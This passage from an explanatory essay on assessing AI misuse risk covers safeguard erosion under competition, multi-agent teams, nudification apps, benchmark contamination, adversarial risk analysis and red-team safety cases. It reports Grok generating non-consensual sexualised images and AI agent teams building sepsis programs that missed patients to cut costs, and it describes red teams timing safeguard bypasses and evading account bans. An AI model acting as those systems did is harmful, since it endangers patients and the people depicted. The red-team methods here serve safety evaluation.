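Anthropic argues for flexibility on the grounds that a company that pauses alone to improve its protections could leave the world less safe, even though it kept its promise. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its chance to study the most advanced models and influence how others treat them.

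This is a serious argument about pausing, but a weaker one about safeguards. A company can keep a misuse filter and still train its next model. The filter costs money and drives away some customers, but the company would lose much more by halting development. In the example, the filter also keeps preventing attacks as long as anyone uses the guarded model. There would be a good case for dropping it only if almost all users had left, or if the money saved would do more for safety elsewhere.

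Regulators in biology sometimes reason in a somewhat similar way, that one more laboratory working with a virus adds less risk if several already do than it would with a new pathogen. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so none of them can decide for itself to be less careful because another laboratory is careless.

Critics fear a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everybody. OpenAI's conditions partly address this. Suppose company A has strong safeguards, company B has weaker ones, and both follow OpenAI's rule. A may lower its safeguards to just above B's, but B can't lower its own, because A's are still stronger. So two companies that follow the rule can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. However, a third company outside the rule can lead both to lower theirs, and developers of open-weight models whose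 safeguards users can remove already have roughly this effect. Google's wording lacks even the limit in OpenAI's rule, since it would allow a company to match its rival.

Risk can also creep up without a race. If five companies in turn weaken their safeguards and each raises the total risk by 10%, the combined increase is

**1.1⁵ − 1 ≈ 0.61**

or 61%. Each company could honestly say that it had added only 10% to the risk it found. Starting from 0.305, the total would reach about 0.49 additional successful attacks a year. A fixed baseline would expose this sooner, because by the third step the increase since the start would be 33%. Anthropic's promise to report absolute risk should help too, but only if someone compares its reports with other companies' and adds up the results. Williams and colleagues think the danger is greatest if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

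The objection about poor knowledge is somewhat weaker than when it was raised, because a company could now cite the government institutes' tests as evidence that K3, for example, will attempt offensive operations. But those tests don't show how many attackers would move to K3, which determines whether the total stays level, and they reveal little about the protections around a competitor's closed model.

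In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic damaged trust by breaking promises people had relied on, which made future agreements harder, both between AI companies and with governments. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old commitments in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy, maintains that making such specific commitments was the original mistake. If so, replacing them is more honest than keeping them until they become inconvenient. But other companies deciding whether to make binding commitments will have noticed that their most safety-minded competitor chose not to.

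Anthropic's supporters can point to sacrifices it has made anyway. In October the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied with a list that included delaying Mythos and filtering very aggressively in biology. The delay gave defenders several months to find flaws. It is good evidence of what the company has been willing to do, though investors and competitors may put more pressure on it after it goes public.

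The law might restrain a company even if its own policy doesn't. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine could argue that he would have fallen ill without its asbestos, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. A company that recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor would also find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

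### Agreeing on limits instead

In the example, the first developer's safeguards prevent 0.095 attacks a year when the rival has none. If the rival adopted equally good safeguards, the total would fall from 0.305 back to 0.02, a reduction of 0.285, which is three times as large. That supports Anthropic's view that the industry as a whole determines most of the risk, and it makes an agreement more valuable than permission to match the least careful company.

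The leading companies say they want something of this kind. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's investor filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the industry does, although it will admit embedded outside evaluators either way. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards to solve collective action problems, with shared definitions of good evidence and agreed baselines for the rigour of safeguards. OpenAI wants the discussions to cover open as well as closed models. That would be essential in the example, because an agreement that left out the unguarded rival would do nothing about its fifteen attackers.

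An agreement could also limit how capable AI systems may become. To exceed a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. If it could not use a competitor's weak safeguards to justify its own, the test would be closer to absolute risk than to marginal risk.

An agreement like this needs a measure of ability that every company accepts. One possibility is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better prediction lowers the score, so a probability of one in four gives a perplexity of 4. The calculation takes little compute and is easy to repeat on any agreed collection of text.

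Predicting text is only part of what makes a model useful to an attacker. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, could make it much better at finding software flaws while hardly changing its perplexity. A company could then stay within the agreed perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous.

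## How customers, app makers and commercial pressure change what was tested

Developers that compete on capability also compete for customers, and customers can change a model's risk without meaning any harm. They connect it to their own systems, use it more as it gets cheaper, and may switch to another product if it refuses too often. Competing for customers also gives developers a reason to finish testing quickly and publish high scores.

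### What a customer adds to a model

An app maker that buys access to a model writes its own instructions for it, connects it to files and other software, and may let it remember earlier conversations or spend longer on each answer. Better supporting software can make a model much more capable, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. Businesses have as much reason as attackers to look for such gains.

As at Binance, the customer also decides what the model can access, which affects safety even without an attacker. A model that misunderstands one instruction in a thousand may produce an odd paragraph if it can only write text, but it may delete a database if it has permission to do so. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) more privileges than they needed. Only 22% applied access controls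 consistently. The paper also cites IBM's finding that 97% of organisations reporting an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI, although organisations without incidents may lack them just as often.

The people who work with a model change too. Trivedi and colleagues describe a future in which radiologists who rely on AI catch fewer of its errors, much as pilots who rely on autopilot can lose flying skill. A safety finding that assumes a competent human reviewer would weaken even if the model stayed the same. If the reviewer at first caught 90% of the model's errors and later caught 70%, three times as many would get through.

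### From one agent to several

Developers mostly test AI agents one at a time, but customers increasingly run them in teams. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams were better than single agents at achieving business goals but behaved less ethically.

A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), looked for the reason. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases in a test group of 100 would cost at least $1,445 a patient.

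The researchers gave the job either to a single agent or to a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught about 16 fewer of the 28 patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a task that involved recommending news articles while limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent is therefore weak evidence that a team will do well, even if the gap between them was small on another task.

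Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer on a team looked after one part of the program, and teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference was 4 points after the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. This may somewhat overstate how much the behaviours explain, because the AI model that labelled them knew how each run had ended. The link was also weaker in the news task.

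Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other developers' models may need a different remedy.

Agents can also meet because their users share something. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everybody with a team of agents, one per person, that could exchange messages. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives results for three of the settings, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

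| What people shared | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| A queue for software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| A fully booked clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person had a request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did. The request nearly always reached the agent that made the booking, but that agent often booked before reading it. When the software blocked the booking until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them unchanged.

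Some of these failures are easy to fix once somebody has noticed them. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3%, well above the single agent's. But Paliskara and colleagues needed different fixes in different settings, and when the agents belong to strangers, there may be nobody who can apply them.

### Rare failures at scale

A model that fails once in a million uses causes one failure a day at a million daily uses, and 1,000 a day at a billion. A lower price can increase use that much without any change to the model.

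Ordinary testing can't rule out very rare failures. If a developer runs 100,000 tests and sees no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses a day would produce 30 failures a day, and a billion would produce 30,000. Whether the test was large enough therefore depends on how much the system is used after release.

Failures may also happen at the same time, because copies of a model tend to react alike. In a route-choice experiment reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 129 of the 240 human participants averaged under 60 minutes a journey, and none of the AI agents did. The agents kept avoiding the emptier road after a shared warning, whereas people may have spread out because their habits differed. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence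 of increased capacity* (2026) similarly reports that, in two of the models tested, groups of nine agents used the available services much better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one.

An average of 1,000 failures a day could therefore mean a million failures on one day in a thousand and none on the others. An operator might see nothing wrong for two years, and the developer would have no time to respond when the failures came.

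### Demand for fewer restrictions

Developers lose some customers when their models refuse requests, and a less restrictive product can attract those customers. In early January 2026, news broke that xAI's chatbot Grok would produce undressed images of people, including minors, on request. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* that Grok's daily downloads rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly a million. According to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), Grok's US market share rose from 14% to 17.8% in a month.

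These figures suggest that the scandal didn't drive many customers away. They don't show how many people came for the images, because publicity alone could have increased downloads, and Grok had already grown from 1.9% to 14% during 2025.

Other developers face the same pressure. In February, OpenAI was planning an adult mode for ChatGPT, and Kantrowitz expects pressure for growth to increase as AI companies sell shares to the public. Sexual conversation between a chatbot and a consenting adult needn't harm anyone, but the developer has to separately test the version that allows it.

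### Nudification apps and the European ban

"Nudification" apps use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, usually without that person's consent. This market shows how little one company's refusals can reduce total harm.

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. X, the social network where Grok posts, then announced new limits. Nine Reuters journalists tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and each other. They told it that the subjects had not consented, and they didn't ask for full nudity. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and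 Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests.

A safety finding that those three products refuse such requests would have been accurate, but it would have been almost no help in estimating how many images people were making, because specialised sellers also supplied them. eWeek's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads* reports that the apps the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found in Apple's and Google's stores had 483 million downloads and over $122 million in lifetime revenue. Both companies removed apps when researchers or reporters pointed them out. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that more than half of those ads promoted sites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta.

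Sellers can build on open-weight models without a leading developer's cooperation. AI Forensics audited small apps on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and The Next Web reports that only 3% of them moderated their own output. Even if an app is removed, its underlying model remains available for building another.

The Grok episode helped persuade European lawmakers to add a ban on AI "nudification" to the EU's AI Act. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it covers systems sold for nudification, systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, and the use of AI to make nudified images. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives abuse detection as an example of an adequate measure. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

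The requirement for reasonable measures matters most for competition. A general-purpose developer can no longer lawfully win European customers by dropping a safeguard that its rivals keep, but a small seller outside Europe has much less to lose by ignoring the requirement. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) had warned in October that Europe's strongest existing duties fell on the largest platforms, while most of the harm was on small, often offshore sites.

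*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. At least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) adds that the only site that seemed to be down operated under Estonian law.

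One morning is too early to judge the ban. Compliance is also hard to test, because a tester can't use a real person's photograph without consent. Mantzarlis and a colleague used an AI-generated face, and none of the ten sites rejected it. That doesn't prove the sites would accept a photograph of a real person who had refused, but it gives no reason to think they check for consent. The article suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process images or allow tests with donated photographs.

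Authorities may have more success with the companies that serve the sellers. According to a press release from the Austrian Greens (Grüne, 2026), all ten sites used the internet company Cloudflare, eight let visitors log in with a Google account, and at least five took payment through mainstream services such as Visa or PayPal. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop such apps from spreading. National regulators share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, but Austria had not yet named an authority when the ban began.

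### Less time to test and less meaningful scores

Commercial pressure also affects how developers produce safety findings. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios they were getting days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reports that testers often share one connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large evaluations in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them.

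A report that testers found no bypass is weaker evidence if they had less time to look. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious bypass exists, and that a team would need ten working days on average to find it, with the same chance each day. A team with fifteen days would miss it about 22% of the time, and a team with three days about 74% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the probability that a bypass exists is still about 18% after fifteen days of testing and 43% after three. A reader who isn't told how long the team had can't tell which probability applies.

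Scores on public benchmarks have a different weakness. Companies advertise them, and the questions and answers can end up in training data, with or without anyone intending it. If a model can really solve 60% of a benchmark and has seen the answers to a random 30% of the questions, it will score

**0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72**

or 72%. It will then beat a rival that has seen no answers and can solve 68%. The more customers rely on the score, the more it costs a company to keep the questions out of its training data, which is a commercial form of the Goodhart effect.

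If every model scores 95% on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that such scores may mean companies are training on the benchmark. That is only a suspicion, and the models may instead have become good enough to answer the questions without such training.

A model that has seen the answers to a test of dangerous skills will look more dangerous than it is, which at least encourages caution. But learning to refuse the exact requests in a public safety test will make a model look safer than it is, because attackers won't limit themselves to those requests.

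New, private questions would help, but they are expensive. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with a hundred of them could cost $10 million and would lose much of its value once the flaws became public.

### When customers, insurers and courts reward safety

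Commercial pressure can also favour safety. ChatGPT and Gemini refused all the journalists' requests yet had more American users than Grok, so strict refusals in this area are at least compatible with leading the market.

Customers have a strong reason to insist on safety when they bear the losses themselves. Choi models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is

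**(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d**

where θ is the AI's capability, μ is the firm's readiness to use it, and λ is the severity of a breach. The model assumes that firms give more capable AI wider access, so a breach does more damage. If λθ is greater than 1 and the firm spends the best amount on security, its best level of deployment is

**α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)**

as long as this is positive. With μ = 4 and λ = 4, an increase in capability from 1 to 4 makes the firm cut its deployment from 2 to 1. Deployment returns to 2 only when capability reaches 9. But if three quarters of the loss falls on other people, the firm acts as if λ were 1, and at a capability of 4 it chooses a deployment of 5 instead of 1.

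This model is theoretical, and many firms are probably less careful than the one it describes, since 74% of organisations in the survey gave agents excessive privileges. The agent experiments are also consistent with the idea that it matters who bears the loss. When separate agents wasted a shared computing budget, their users got less work done and had a reason to demand something better. In the sepsis task, the programs that missed more patients also saved money, so a buyer who looked only at costs would have preferred them.

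An insurer that pays for breaches has a reason to demand access controls or charge more to firms without them, but this incentive is not evidence that insurers have made AI safer.

The evidence for public and legal pressure is better. X restricted Grok's public posts after worldwide outrage, and the surge of sexualised images there subsided, although the separate chatbot kept producing them. European regulators opened investigations, and lawmakers passed the ban within months. Euronews (2026) reports that national authorities can now remove unsafe AI products from the EU market, which could cost a large company more than a fine.

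Courts may find it harder to assign liability when AI agents work in teams. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, but one agent now often divides a job among others built by different companies. If a patient were harmed because none of those agents had checked the whole system, each company could say that its own part had worked.

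## How assessors allow for adaptation before release

A developer can account for likely responses in its first assessment. One method, adversarial risk analysis, came out of work on counterterrorism and competition between companies. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines ordinary risk analysis with game theory. The analyst works through the attacker's decision problem to estimate how likely each action is, then chooses a defence.

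### Two routes to the same harm

Suppose attackers can reach some harm by two routes. Attempts succeed 30% of the time on the first route and 20% on the second, and 80% of attackers use the first. The chance that an average attempt succeeds is

**0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28**

A new safeguard then cuts success on the first route to 0.05. The risk falls to 0.08 if nobody changes route, but only to 0.20 if everyone on the first route moves to the second. In that second case, the safeguard removes 29% of the risk instead of 71%.

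If only a share *s* of the first-route attackers move, the risk is 0.08 + 0.12*s*. Suppose the same money could instead have protected both routes moderately, cutting success on each to 0.12. The risk would then be 0.12 wherever attackers went, which is better only if more than a third of the first-route attackers would move. Assessors can't tell which choice is better from tests of the safeguards alone, because the answer depends on how many attackers would move.

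### Why multiplying fixed numbers misleads

American agencies used to rank terrorist threats by multiplying threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that this ignores correlations between the three. An attacker who picks the right moment creates such a correlation. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance of success on half of all days and no chance on the others, and someone attacks on half of all days. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 successes a day, but if the attacker strikes only on days when an attack can succeed, the true figure is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

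The misuse calculation also multiplies its terms, so it has the same weakness. A stronger safeguard lowers the chance of a bypass, but it may also change how many attackers try the model and which ones remain.

Cox also thought it was a mistake to guess directly how likely an intelligent opponent is to take a particular action. He preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and uses those predictions to choose one.

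The American government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment relied on guesses of this kind. Dozens of experts estimated the probability that terrorists would choose a particular target, choose a particular pathogen, acquire it and so on, and analysts multiplied the estimates along each branch of a tree of events. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised how the assessment treated terrorists' behaviour and found mathematical mistakes that had corrupted results. Five members of the review committee complained in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that the experts had assessed terrorists' decisions as they would an earthquake or a reactor failure.

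Critics of probability trees argued that the method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant, because it multiplies several small probabilities. That criticism is a little unfair, since a tree with many unlikely branches can still add up to a large risk. The method's more basic fault is that its probabilities stay the same when the defences change, so it can't show what a new defence would achieve.

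The committee proposed three alternatives, all of which calculate the terrorists' best actions from their objectives. Despite the criticism, the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) still considered threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break risk into parts.

### Working through the attacker's problem

David Banks, who served on that committee, was also one of the three authors of the 2009 paper. In a later account of the method, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe an analysis that goes roughly as follows:

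1. List the possible defences and the possible attacks.
2. Estimate how each attack would turn out against each defence.
3. Describe the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs as ranges, with a probability for each value.
4. Draw many imaginary attackers from those ranges, work out the best attack for each, and count how often each attack comes up.
5. Choose the defence with the best average outcome.

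In one version of the model in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), attackers see the defender's controls before they choose. This fits a public AI model, whose safeguards anyone can probe. The analyst then has to repeat the fourth step for every defence:

**expected harm under a defence = sum over all attacks of (chance that attackers choose the attack when they face this defence × expected harm if they do)**

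In the two-route example, switching might take an attacker time and training. Suppose the analyst expresses this effort in percentage points of success, and thinks that any value from 0 to 20 is equally likely. Once the safeguard is in place, the second route offers 15 points more than the first, so the 75% of first-route attackers whose effort is below 15 points switch. The expected risk is then 0.08 + 0.12 × 0.75 = 0.17. Protecting both routes is better, with an expected risk of 0.12.

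The analyst is uncertain about luck, about what attackers want and what resources they have, and about how they make decisions. The last is easy to overlook. Some attackers calculate carefully, some repeat whatever worked before, and some try to guess what the defender expects of them. Banks and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely go beyond two levels of this guessing about each other's expectations, which limits how many levels the analyst must model.

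According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), researchers have applied the method to piracy, counterterrorism, cybersecurity and classifiers that face an adversary. Some recent AI risk models use parts of it. Righetti's bioterrorism model, for instance, let the number of attempts rise as AI improved. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations haven't taken even the first step of systematically listing the ways people could misuse their systems.

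### Testing as if the attacker had already succeeded

Assessors can do less forecasting if they test a model's capabilities without its safeguards, because they don't have to predict how attackers would bypass those safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to cause harm from those based on measures that control the model.

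Better tools can still overturn a finding that a model cannot do something, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo, so testers also have to draw out as much of the model's ability as they can. Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commit to matching the relevant attackers' skill at this. They must also test with the kinds of tools that customers are likely to connect, including those already used with similar models. Test teams get access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to do the work. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but some outside testers in 2026 had only a few days before a release.

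Testers who match attackers' skill now may fall behind within months. Buhl and colleagues' safety case allows for a year of improvement in prompting and tools, which is one way to test against later attackers, but it requires a forecast of how much difference that improvement will make.

### Leaving a safety margin

A *safety margin* is the gap a developer keeps between the assessed risk and the acceptable limit, to allow for error and change. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires one and lists the uncertainties it must account for. The multipliers in the table are invented to show how these allowances combine.

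| What could be wrong or change | Examples in the Code | Invented multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the risk | Capabilities improve after the assessment | 1.5 |
| The assessment itself | Tests miss some of the model's ability; similar assessments have been inaccurate | 1.5 |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | Someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them | 3 |

Suppose the misuse sum gives 0.02 additional successful attacks a year and the limit is 0.1, a fivefold margin. If only one of the three changes happened, the risk would stay below the limit, since even a threefold increase gives only 0.06. If all three happened, the risk would be 0.02 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 0.135, which is over the limit. A developer that checks each uncertainty separately could therefore choose too small a margin. The same event can also cause several of these changes. For example, a new tool might improve the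 model's work and also help attackers find bypasses.

The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and developers set their own limits. The Code is voluntary, though the European Commission confirms in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers have to define their limits in advance, so they can't adjust them to suit a particular release.

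A safety margin gives weak protection if the limit is vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against practice in other dangerous industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without any way to measure them. The companies may do better in practice than on paper, but outsiders can't check the size of a margin without a published limit to measure it from.

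### Opening access in stages

Developers can also release a model gradually. The Code's examples are limiting access to vetted users, widening it as monitoring results come in, and not offering the model's parameters for download at first.

A first stage that passes without problems is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the amount of searching for bypasses is proportional to the number of users, 100 days with 10,000 users produce as much searching as one day with a million. The first stage probably produces even less than this, because the developer chose the first users partly for their trustworthiness, and few of them will try to misuse the model. A developer could learn more by paying some of them to attack it.

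The better argument for releasing in stages is that developers can still correct mistakes. A developer that finds a serious problem among 10,000 users can delay the next stage, and defenders can use the time to prepare, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. But a developer can't reverse the release of a model's weights, and the closed stages provide little evidence about how people will use a model they can modify.

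### From hours of testing to a risk estimate

Red teams report how long they needed to bypass a safeguard, and the times range from minutes to hours. It isn't obvious how much risk a five-hour bypass represents. Clymer and colleagues give a worked method for converting such times into expected harm.

The developer first sets a limit on the expected harm per year. Experts then write a set of requests that covers what a novice would need for one route to that harm. Red team members can attempt the requests in any order and use any resource a novice could obtain, including bypasses sold on black markets. They earn bonuses for success, and they hold no shares in the company because shares could give them a reason to try less hard. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the unprotected model.

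Account bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer measures their effect separately. It tells a tester when a ban would have happened and adds the time another team needed to get around the identity checks. The developer then plots requests against hours and extends the curve past the end of the test.

The next step is to ask how many attackers would spend that much time. In the paper's uplift model,

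**expected yearly harm = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success, given how long different attackers persist**

The developer calculates this with the protected model and again with no model, and the difference is the risk the model adds. Suppose ten novices try each year. Anyone who completes the work has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who stops early has none. With an unprotected model, the work takes 60 days and 120 requests. The red team's curve shows that safeguards add half a day per request, or 60 days in all.

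| Situation | Days needed | Share who would persist | Successes per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 5% | 0.05 | – |
| Model with safeguards | 120 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.35 |

In this example the safeguards remove about 70% of the added risk.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure, in which someone publishes a universal bypass that completely disables the safeguards. The risk takes time to rise because novices still need weeks or months to do the rest of the work. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time.

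The finished safety case consists of three claims: testing and quick repairs keep the risk from this route below the limit, the model can't add serious risk by any other route, and the safeguards will stay in place. The case depends on the developer continuing to test the model after release.

The method allows for attackers who give up, but it mostly leaves out those who change plans. The uplift model assumes that novices send a protected model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one. It doesn't cover someone who asks another company's model half of the questions. The simulation also assumes that a published bypass doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when they start. If the news doubled the number of attempts, the risk would rise further and reach the limit sooner, and one month might be too long.

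Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits slow projects and is hard to apply where a few requests could cause great harm, so it is poorly suited to fast cyberattacks.

### The British principles

Their safety case builds on a five-step process from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. First, a developer states what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it considers and what it assumes. Second, it describes the safeguards, including those meant to keep the others effective over time. Third, it gathers evidence, and outsiders either produce some of it or check the developer's own. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough.

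The last step is the most useful allowance for adaptation. Under these principles, an excellent red-team result isn't sufficient if the developer has no plan to repeat the test. But the principles set no minimum strength for safeguards, so a company could follow all five steps and still set itself an easy requirement. The institute sees value in publishing the justification, with redactions if necessary, which would at least let outsiders notice if the requirement was too easy.

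### What if nobody knows what attackers want?

All of these methods require assumptions about who the attackers are, and critics can reasonably ask what those assumptions are based on. Serious attackers conceal their aims and resources, and catastrophic attacks are too rare to provide much data. Banks and colleagues accept that the attacker's likely choice is the hardest quantity to obtain, and that every version of their method takes significant effort.

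Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that even perfectly calibrated experts can give the wrong probabilities, because attackers may investigate their options and act on something the experts don't know. Attackers may also read the assessment and make it wrong by responding to it, for example by avoiding the two attacks that experts ranked most likely out of five. A public system card gives attackers a similar opportunity, since it shows which kinds of misuse a company has tested most thoroughly.

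One reply is to use ranges. In the two-route example, if an analyst believes 40% to 90% of first-route attackers would switch routes, they don't need a more exact figure, because protecting both routes is better anywhere in that range. A range of 10% to 90% wouldn't settle the choice. Ranges for AI risk can be very wide. For example, the top of Righetti's range for epidemics caused by lone attackers was seventy times the bottom.

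Brown and Cox prefer to choose the defence whose worst plausible result is least bad. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can afford to reduce the toll of B to 100,000, or the toll of both to 200,000. Their figures give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend against B only | Partly defend against both |
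|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The initial odds favour defending against B, and that would be the right choice if the attacker could learn nothing more. But an attacker who discovers that B won't work can switch to A, which is undefended. The partial defence has a worst case of 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000.

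Attackers on AI models are often closer to the bottom row than the top one, because safeguards are easy to test. Testing also deters some attackers. In the bottom row, there is a 28% chance that the attacker finds neither attack would work and makes no attempt. Publishing good evidence that a safeguard is strong could therefore reduce attacks, although it might also direct other attackers to a weaker safeguard.

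Planning for the worst case can make the expected outcome worse, as in the top row, where the cautious defence doubles the expected deaths. Banks and colleagues criticise game theory for a similar reason. It generally assumes that opponents will do the most damaging thing possible, which leads to recommendations for expensive protection, but many opponents are not that ruthless or calculating.

The remaining option is to use a larger safety margin, but its drawbacks can grow quickly. If an assessor doubles each of the four factors in the misuse calculation to be careful, the result is 16 times the best estimate, rising from 0.02 to 0.32. With a limit of 0.1, the developer would have to hold back or further restrict a model whose best estimate was a fifth of the limit. Users would lose the model's benefits, and some might switch to a rival with weaker safeguards. Clymer and colleagues warn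 that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf", and a company that has seen several false alarms may take the next one less seriously.

How much caution is justified depends partly on whether the developer can correct a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own computers can start with its best estimate and a moderate margin, then tighten the safeguards if misuse grows. It can't do this once it has published the weights, so it has more reason to plan for the worst case before publishing them.

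## How a failing safety finding is noticed after release

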